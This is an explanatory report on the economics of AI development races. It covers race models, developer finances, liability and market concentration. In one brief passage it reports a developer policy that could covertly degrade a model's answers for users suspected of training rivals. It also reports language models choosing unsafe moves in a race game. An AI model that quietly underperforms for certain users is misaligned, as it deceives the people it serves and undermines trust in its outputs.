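Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and is otherwise worth 80 to the firm that builds it first. Building it has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 50. Joining the race with an even chance of winning cuts that expected loss to 30.

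Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety. With more firms than that, it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project or a believable promise by one firm to go slowly.

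In an earlier paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study a race in which firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Whether cheaper computing makes identical firms safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as AI systems improve. Suppose a firm doubles its spending on both. If the extra safety work more than makes up for the added danger of a more capable system, cheaper computing reduces the risk of disaster. Otherwise, it increases the risk.

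They also found that a small subsidy for a single firm can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one makes a disaster very unlikely. With that large a subsidy, the other firms can no longer compete, so the favored firm can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that better performance helps a firm win the prize but doesn't make the prize larger.

### When waiting offers no protection

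Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous potential disaster may not slow a race. Tan considers two players, which could be firms or countries, deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Their expected payoffs are

first = chance of success × winner's share of the prize − chance of disaster × loss − cost of deploying

second = chance of success × loser's share of the prize − chance of disaster × loss.

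A player suffers the same loss from a disaster whether they finish first or second, so the loss cancels out when they compare the two outcomes.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and failure costs each player 100. If the winner takes the whole prize, going first is better than going second once the prize is worth more than 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. But deployment is profitable in itself only if the prize is worth more than (10 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.8 = 37.5. Between those values, a player deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If failure would cost each player 500, the region extends from 12.5 to 137.5.

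A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own AGI would succeed 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent, going first avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

The argument assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If waiting led the other to wait too, or gave both time to make their systems safer, the size of the disaster would matter again. It matters in Polborn's model, where a firm increases the danger by loosening its restraints further than its rivals have. In another model, cited by Tan, players decide whether to start racing at all, and they can cooperate if the potential disaster is worse than losing the advantage of going first.

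### Splitting the prize

If the winner and loser shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to rush. Tan calculates that a smaller share for the loser can be enough to make the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them together:

loser's share = chance of disaster × loss / (cost + 2 × chance of disaster × loss).

In the example, this is 20 / (10 + 40), or 40 percent. Neither player would then deploy until the prize was worth at least 62.5, instead of 12.5. If a disaster would cost each player 500, the loser's share would have to be about 48 percent.

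In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack studied a different way to share the prize, in which firms promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Adding this promise, called a windfall clause, to Armstrong and colleagues' model makes the race safer because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Now suppose both firms promise to donate half the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents.

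| | No promise | Half the prize donated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 20% |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Both firms gain, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the money the winner gives away. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign the promise when the race is more dangerous. In their model the promise takes effect only if every firm signs it, so no firm has to give up profits while its rivals keep theirs. The main difficulty is enforcement, since the winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

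Tan also considers requiring a player to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. This penalty falls only on the player that goes first, whereas all players share the loss from a disaster. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster. Nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

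### Whether two firms can agree to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits while they develop a dangerous technology. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

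A monopolist in this model stops when the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. Two competing firms go at least that far, assuming a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own. If the firms can see each other stop, there is also a point beyond which neither will go, because each knows the other will stop as soon as it does.

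The gap between the monopolist's stopping point and this upper limit depends on how the firms compete. The table shows the total risk of disaster implied by two of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples.

| How the firms compete | Risk if a monopolist decides when to stop | Risk at the upper limit for two firms |
|---|---|---|
| For shares of a prize that grows with their technology | 44% | 78% |
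| By selling the same product, with better technology lowering their costs | 23% | 25% |

Competition greatly increases the risk when a small lead wins a much larger share, but hardly matters in the more ordinary market.

In the ordinary market, firms also stop sooner if they already earn good profits. When the most that any customer would pay rises from 5 to 8, the risk at the upper limit falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent. The firms have wider margins to protect, and further cost savings add proportionately less to their profits. The franchise-value hypothesis can therefore still hold during a race if the firms already have large profits and would gain little by moving ahead.

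Stopping is harder if a firm doesn't immediately find out that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If the news takes long enough to arrive, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, racing would cause a disaster after one year on average. The firms might race until disaster only if news of a stop took more than 15 years on average to arrive, so secrecy alone would have to be extreme to cause this outcome.

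Mistrust makes the problem worse. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and news takes two years on average. With the same numbers as before, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, neither firm ever stops.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or race until there is a disaster.
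- Above about 17 percent, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever.

Faster news doesn't always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees its rival stop. If each firm thinks its rival has an 8 percent chance of being rational, both could stop immediately when news takes three years. When it takes one year, each prefers to wait for the other, so neither stops. When it takes four months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would soon follow.

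### What the models assume about a single firm

These models mostly favor having one firm over two, but for different reasons.

| Model | Effect of more firms | What a single firm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more danger | Choose full safety, because it wins anyway |
| Polborn | Less danger beyond two firms if the prize is small | Develop more safely than competing firms |
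| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | Face less pressure to put speed before safety |
| Tan | The loss from disaster still cancels out | Deploy once it expects to gain by doing so |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms go at least as far as one | Stop when more progress isn't worth the risk |

Polborn states that a single developer would be safer but doesn't model one. In Polborn's condition, the incentive to be reckless is zero when there is only one firm (N = 1). The prize has a fixed size and a firm without rivals is certain to win it, so the firm gains nothing from a more powerful technology. The same is true in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

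A real monopolist could usually earn more by making a better product or launching it sooner. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, and in one of their examples the monopolist accepts a 44 percent risk of disaster.

None of the models includes the ways rivals can make a firm safer, for example by giving customers an alternative. They also mostly take the number of firms as given. If firms must race to become the monopolist, much of the danger may come before one of them wins.

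The researchers chose their equations and numbers to make the models workable, and none fitted a model to data from real races. The models can show which conditions would make a third firm helpful or harmful, but not how dangerous any actual industry is.

### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a simple race game online in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

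The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied. A winner could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also could not predict people's choices from a separate test of how much risk each person liked to take.

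The scoring may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that single choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the player's expected score rises to about 99.

The other player's last move seemed to matter more. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the other had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was less consistent. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

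The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every race had two players. A setback also hurt only the winner, while most of the models assume a disaster that hurts everyone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model's choices varied much less from race to race than people's did.

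Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. The effect of a model's position in the race depended on its instructions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the researchers told it that its company's executive liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

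The models may not have understood what they could win or lose. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

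## Whether AI developers have profits that an accident would destroy

Under the no-gambling condition, an AI developer has reason to be careful only if it has future rents that a disaster would end. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are start-ups that sell little besides AI. Google and Meta pay for their AI work with profits from advertising, so they have different things to lose.

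### What developers earn now

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It lost about $1.09 for every dollar of sales. Anthropic sold more and came much closer to covering its costs (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

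| Billions of dollars, 2026 | OpenAI, 2nd quarter | OpenAI, 3rd quarter | Anthropic, 2nd quarter | Anthropic, 3rd quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −10.1 | −10.9 | About 2.2 | About 2.5 |
| Adjusted margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

Adjusted figures leave out some real costs. Anthropic's exclude the shares it gives employees and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. With those included, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed those donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The two companies also count sales made through partners differently, so their margins are only roughly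 comparable.

A developer can have market power and still lose money. OpenAI could charge far more for each request than it costs to answer and still run a loss, because it also pays to train future models. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second, but Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers. The ratio doesn't show how much Anthropic makes on each sale.

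OpenAI clearly earns no rent at present. Anthropic's case is less clear because its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, but it made an operating loss over the same period.

Alphabet, which owns Google, made an operating profit of about $112 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $69 billion, according to their annual reports. Most of both companies' profit came from advertising. Some of Google's profit is probably rent, because a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. But these profits don't show that either company earns a rent from AI.

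### Profits that investors only hope for

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, a record according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

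Current profit accounts for little of Anthropic's market value. The company's adjusted profit is about $10 billion a year, which would be worth $100 billion if it stayed at that level forever and investors discounted it at 10 percent. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before the listing. After subtracting these amounts and the money raised in the listing, about four-fifths of the share price still depends on profits that Anthropic has yet to earn. OpenAI, which has no current profit, has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

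Profits that a firm only hopes to earn still count towards its franchise value. An accident that destroyed Anthropic would cost its shareholders more than a trillion dollars. But hoped-for profits may discourage risk-taking less than a steady income of the same value would.

Two firms could each be worth $1 trillion for different reasons. One earns a steady profit, while the other has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Both can take a shortcut that carries a 5 percent chance of ruin. The first firm refuses because the shortcut would cost it $50 billion on average and would not raise its income. The second firm takes the shortcut if its chance of success, assuming it avoids ruin, rises from 10 percent to more than about 10.5 percent.

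Anthropic may be more like the second firm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If so, a more cautious Anthropic would be worth much less than its share price suggests, and only that smaller value counts in the no-gambling condition.

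Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these commitments, and could struggle to meet them if growth slows.

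These commitments resemble debt. If sales fell short of expectations, the owners might have little left to lose, which would tempt them to gamble like the owners of a bank with almost no capital.

### How secure a lead in AI is

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had revenue of roughly $3.5 billion and Anthropic had $1.4 billion. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. The franchise-value hypothesis requires secure future profits, and a market where the leader can be overtaken so quickly doesn't offer them, even if it has few firms.

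Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that no developer is likely to dominate the market for long, even though training a leading model costs a great deal and answering a question costs little. Those costs make AI look like a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. But only a few developers need to pay to train the very best models. Others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, have offered models about as good as the leaders' were six months earlier. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

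Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue because each improvement in a model requires multiplying the computing power used. If halving a model's errors takes ten times as much computing power, a follower's model trained with half the leader's computing power makes only about 23 percent more errors. Better methods also make any given level of performance cheaper to reach over time.

They also doubt that having more users will protect the leaders. Developers once relied mainly on human-written text, so data from users could have improved a popular product. Models now learn more by practicing on tasks that engineers build, where software can check the answers.

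The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman take the opposite view. They argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, that the market is already too concentrated, and that the government should consider regulating prices or financing competitors. They also worry about the markets for chips and cloud computing, which Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out. If a few suppliers dominate those markets, they may take profits that would otherwise go to developers. The high price of Anthropic's short-term computing shows how much a shortage can cost a developer.

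Only three or four developers may be able to build the best models, but each may keep its advantage for just a few months. Their profits from market power then depend on how soon followers catch up.

For example, a developer might release a new model every six months, spend $8 billion on each and earn $10 billion from it before followers catch up. Its rent is $2 billion per model, or $4 billion a year, which gives it a franchise value of $40 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. If followers catch up after five months instead of six, it earns about $8.3 billion per model, and its franchise value falls to less than $7 billion.

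Price cuts are some evidence of this pressure. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. But Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year despite cheaper alternatives, so many customers must be willing to pay for something better. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, though this is better evidence of growing demand than of loyalty, since they may also be buying more from rivals.

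Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues, very thin margins and immense power, and they see advantages in it for consumers. If the franchise-value hypothesis is right, the thin margins would make the companies less careful.

### What a developer would lose after a disaster

A developer could lose its rents because courts made it pay, because customers left or because a government shut it down.

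The law on AI accidents is still developing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, and treated its app as a product for some of her claims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. Victims don't have to prove negligence under it, but they must show that a defect caused their injury.

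Liability gives Anthropic a reason to prevent harm up to roughly the amount its owners could lose, which was about $1.75 trillion at its first-day price. That equals about 175,000 deaths at the $10 million per death that American regulators use. Other people bear any harm beyond that, as in Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

Victims would recover much less than $1.75 trillion. The value based on investors' hopes disappears when a company fails, so a court could collect only the company's cash and what its models, contracts and equipment would sell for. A high share price can therefore give owners a reason to be careful without providing money to compensate victims.

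If AI developers have little profit to lose, insurance may not be enough to make them careful. Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A government could require a smaller amount of coverage, which would still give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions. But the Texas drilling rule worked because insurers could judge each firm's record, and there have been no AI catastrophes from which to judge developers.

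Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm. If a criminal used one of ten similar models to plan a cyberattack and investigators can't tell which, each developer has only a one in ten chance of being responsible. Victims usually have to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused their loss, so none of the developers pays.

Courts have occasionally relaxed the rule that victims must identify which company harmed them. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Such a rule would make each of two equal AI developers responsible for half the harm, but each of twenty responsible for only 5 percent, and some might be too small to pay even that. Open-weight models make it even harder to trace harm to a developer,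 because people can alter them and run them on their own computers.

An AI developer's customers can leave more easily than airlines can leave Boeing. Many business customers can send the same request to another company's model, though they may have to test and adjust their software first. This makes the threat of losing customers more credible, but it also limits how much profit the developer can make from them. If computing power is scarce, rivals may not be able to serve all the customers of a large developer that has an accident. Customers who benefit from a model may also stay if it harmed only outsiders.

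Some of the damage from an accident would fall on every developer. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects a serious failure to hurt investors partly by bringing tighter regulation, which competitors would probably face too. If new rules destroyed $2 trillion of the industry's value, and each developer lost in proportion to its share, a developer with half the industry's value would lose $1 trillion, while one with 5 percent would lose $100 billion. A larger developer therefore has more reason to prevent an accident that would bring such rules, no matter whom the accident would harm.

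People who run an AI company already have strong reasons to avoid human extinction, and the prospect of losing profits adds almost nothing to them. A developer also cannot protect itself from a rival's catastrophe by being careful, as Tan's race model illustrates. Future profits are more likely to affect decisions about disasters that would ruin one company but leave its market intact.

### Whether the government would step in

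In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. After widespread criticism, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout of AI, arguing that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

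OpenAI had nevertheless asked the White House for other help that October. In a public letter, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers, and offering federal loans or guarantees to manufacturers that supply the industry. Such support would lower developers' costs without committing the government to rescue them.

A guarantee for OpenAI's lenders would have weakened their reason to watch the company. But the dispute over the guarantee was about paying for investments that might fail, not about accidents. Altman had separately said that the government would probably end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, and later explained that he meant catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack. If the government compensated the victims and left the developer in business, the developer's owners would keep their rents.

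Sacks's argument works best when there are many developers. A government can more easily let one of five developers fail than one of two, especially if public services depend on the failing company. The developers' spending commitments add to the pressure to rescue them, because suppliers are building data centers that they expect Anthropic and OpenAI to pay for. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone. Google could absorb a large loss, but smaller suppliers and their lenders might not be able to.

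Since the dispute, both companies have continued to attract private money. The government can also threaten a developer's income. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some lawful uses of its models, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

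That case shows that a developer can lose government business for limiting how customers use its models, even without an accident. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's filing lists nationalization as a risk. Whether that prospect makes owners more careful depends on how much the government would pay them.

### Start-ups and rich parents

A developer owned by a rich parent company has more current profit to lose, but an AI accident may not end that profit. Advertisers could keep buying ads on Google's search engine even if regulators shut down one of its AI models. A parent might also put its AI work in a separate subsidiary to limit what victims could claim. And because a rival's chatbot could replace some searches, Google may need to move quickly in AI to protect its existing profits, much as Boeing hurried to respond to Airbus.

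The people in charge don't always have the same stake as other shareholders. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a share that carries no right to profits, though they also own ordinary shares. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The law requires the company to balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose. The trustees may therefore have reasons for caution that don't depend on rents. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so they are less likely than hired managers to leave before a loss occurs.

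The grades below are judgments based on the position in late 2026.

| Condition | Start-up developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Developer inside a rich parent, such as Google or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| It earns rents now | Not met at OpenAI; doubtful at Anthropic | Met, mostly through advertising |
| Its future rents are secure | Weak, because followers catch up within months | Partly met; advertising is well established, but AI could take some of it |
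| It could earn them while being cautious | Weak, because investors are paying for rapid progress | Partly met; existing profits don't depend on having the best model |
| A disaster would end them | Partly met; likely only if others can trace the harm to the firm | Weak to partly met; advertising could survive |
| It has as much to lose as outsiders | Met for moderate harm, not for a catastrophe | Met for larger harm if courts can reach the parent, not for a catastrophe |
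| Its owners don't expect a rescue | Partly met; officials ruled out a bailout, but nobody has tested that promise | Mostly met; the parent can cover large losses itself |
| The people in charge would share the loss | Mostly met for Anthropic's founders, but not for its trustees | Mostly met, because founders keep large stakes and control |

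## Whether fewer and richer AI developers would be more cautious

Some people think AI would be safer with fewer developers because they fear a race, while others think it would be safer with more because they fear a few powerful companies. The evidence is thin and consists mostly of economic models and the conduct of a handful of companies.

### The case for fewer developers

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described a "race to the bottom on safety" as a collective-action problem. All developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each thinks it will gain by not cooperating. Felstead makes a similar argument in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Customers or the fear of expensive regulation may give a company some reason to make its AI safe, but a company in a race has more to lose by being cautious.

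In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety, and comes close to building AGI first.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, but they did not ask for fewer companies.

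Most of the race models also support having fewer firms. Wioletta Dziuda, who worked on one of them, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then helping the rest afford both safety and new capabilities, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Her proposal is close to having fewer and richer developers.

### The case for more developers

If there are several developers, customers can leave one whose model makes too many mistakes. Konwinski adds in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of companies should not decide who may work on the most advanced AI. In 2026, for example, Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after researchers objected.

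Konwinski also argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Boeing employees had doubts about the 737 MAX that never reached the FAA, which is the kind of failure Konwinski warns about.

However, Konwinski's remedy is a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could study advanced AI, not simply more rival companies. Outsiders can find errors in a model when they are able to examine it. A single developer could allow this, and having ten developers would not guarantee it, because all of them might be secretive.

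Rivals can also copy each other's good practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This account comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, and the approach works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about.

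### One developer with competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

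Training on more safety data makes mistakes rarer. The developer first decides how much of this training to do, which helps every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can pay for further training that helps only themselves, and finally they compete for travelers. An agency's cost per sale is

cost with a perfectly trained chatbot + b / (safety data)^β,

where b measures how expensive mistakes are and β how quickly more data reduces them.

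An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The agencies as a group gain nothing when business moves from one to another, so they would spend less on safety if they set their budgets together. Tsoy therefore finds that competition makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

That doesn't mean adding competitors makes chatbots safer. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with fairly similar services, assuming that doubling safety data halves the cost of mistakes. A value of 100 is the amount of data that each of two competing agencies would choose.

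| Number of agencies | Safety data each chooses when competing | Amount that maximizes industry profit | Amount that maximizes profit plus travelers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Each new agency leaves the others with fewer sales, so each saves less by preventing mistakes. With ten agencies, each chooses twice as much safety data as would maximize industry profit, but a third less than it would with only two. The last column doesn't directly include the harm that mistakes do to travelers, so the best amount for society could be higher.

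The developer may spend too little on safety. Better training lets it charge higher fees, but it has to share the gain with the agencies. Suppose it can negotiate half the gain as a fixed fee, and each additional piece of data it collects helps the agencies less than the last. With one plausible set of numbers, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize industry profit. The agencies make up the difference, but at greater expense.

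If there are enough agencies, the developer does all the safety training itself, because one improvement helps every customer. The chatbot can then be less safe than would be best for the industry as a whole if the developer has little bargaining power.

In this model, a developer with more bargaining power never spends less on safety, and often spends more because it can charge for more of the benefit. This is an argument for letting developers have some market power, but it differs from the franchise-value argument, in which firms are careful because they are afraid of losing their future profits.

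Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards for either the developer or its customers don't reduce overall safety spending and can raise it, although very strict standards could drive the developer out of the market or discourage businesses from using AI.

The model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that embarrasses it less often, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. The main model also has only one developer, so it can't show whether a market with two developers would be safer than one with ten.

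### Newcomers with less reputation to lose

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies competition between an established AI developer and a newcomer. They assume the established firm must meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation, because the public and regulators watch it more closely. In the paper's analysis, training a model for safety makes it somewhat less useful to customers.

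The newcomer can therefore offer a better-performing model with less data. Even if the established firm has unlimited data, the newcomer needs only a finite amount to overtake it. Jagadeesan and colleagues also calculate how much data a newcomer with no safety standard needs, using figures based on real language models. Once the established firm's data set is fairly large, multiplying it by 16 multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by only eight. Beyond a certain larger size, more data gives the established firm no further protection.

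The newcomer's advantage comes from its looser safety standard. If the established firm has unlimited data, halving the gap between the two firms' standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about 15 when the gap is already narrower.

The model assumes, rather than shows, that established developers are more careful. If they are, their caution helps less careful firms win their customers. A government could prevent this by holding newcomers to the same standard, but fewer could then enter the market.

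### How developers have behaved

Google's early caution about chatbots fits the idea that richer AI developers are more cautious. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public as a chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned down two engineers' requests to release an earlier version, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers left and founded Character Technologies, which a mother later sued over her son's suicide.

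OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next month, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told employees that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. But in January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in Google's promotional material, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

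Franchise-value theory predicts that a rich firm will hold back, then take more risk when a rival threatens its profits. But Google also had a commercial reason to wait to release a chatbot. People who get an answer from a chatbot may click on fewer search ads, so Google's caution may have protected its advertising as much as the public.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, which describes how it plans to manage severe risks, to let it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision.

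Under clauses like these, a developer with more rivals is more likely to be free to relax its safeguards. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance each year of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, regardless of what the others do. A developer with one rival then has a 10 percent chance each year of being free to relax its own safeguards, while a developer with nine rivals has a 61 percent chance.

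Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the international safety report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most of the industry's risk management measures remain voluntary, so a company can usually change its policy when competition intensifies.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 grades don't show that rich parent companies make developers safer:

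| Developer | Grade | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Investors and AI sales |
| OpenAI | C+ | Investors and AI sales |
| Google DeepMind | C | Parent's advertising business |
| xAI | D | Investors |
| Z.ai | D | Investors |
| Meta | D | Own advertising business |
| DeepSeek | D | Parent's investment business |
| Alibaba | D− | Online shopping and cloud computing |

Start-ups received the two best grades, but also some of the Ds. Eight companies are too few for a reliable comparison, and they differ in many ways besides profit. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, Meta had released its main models with open weights, and three of the eight companies are Chinese. The index also grades companies partly on their published policies and research, so a company that explains itself well may score higher than an equally careful one that doesn't.

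### Slowing down only if others do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh recount the exchange to introduce their race model, described earlier.

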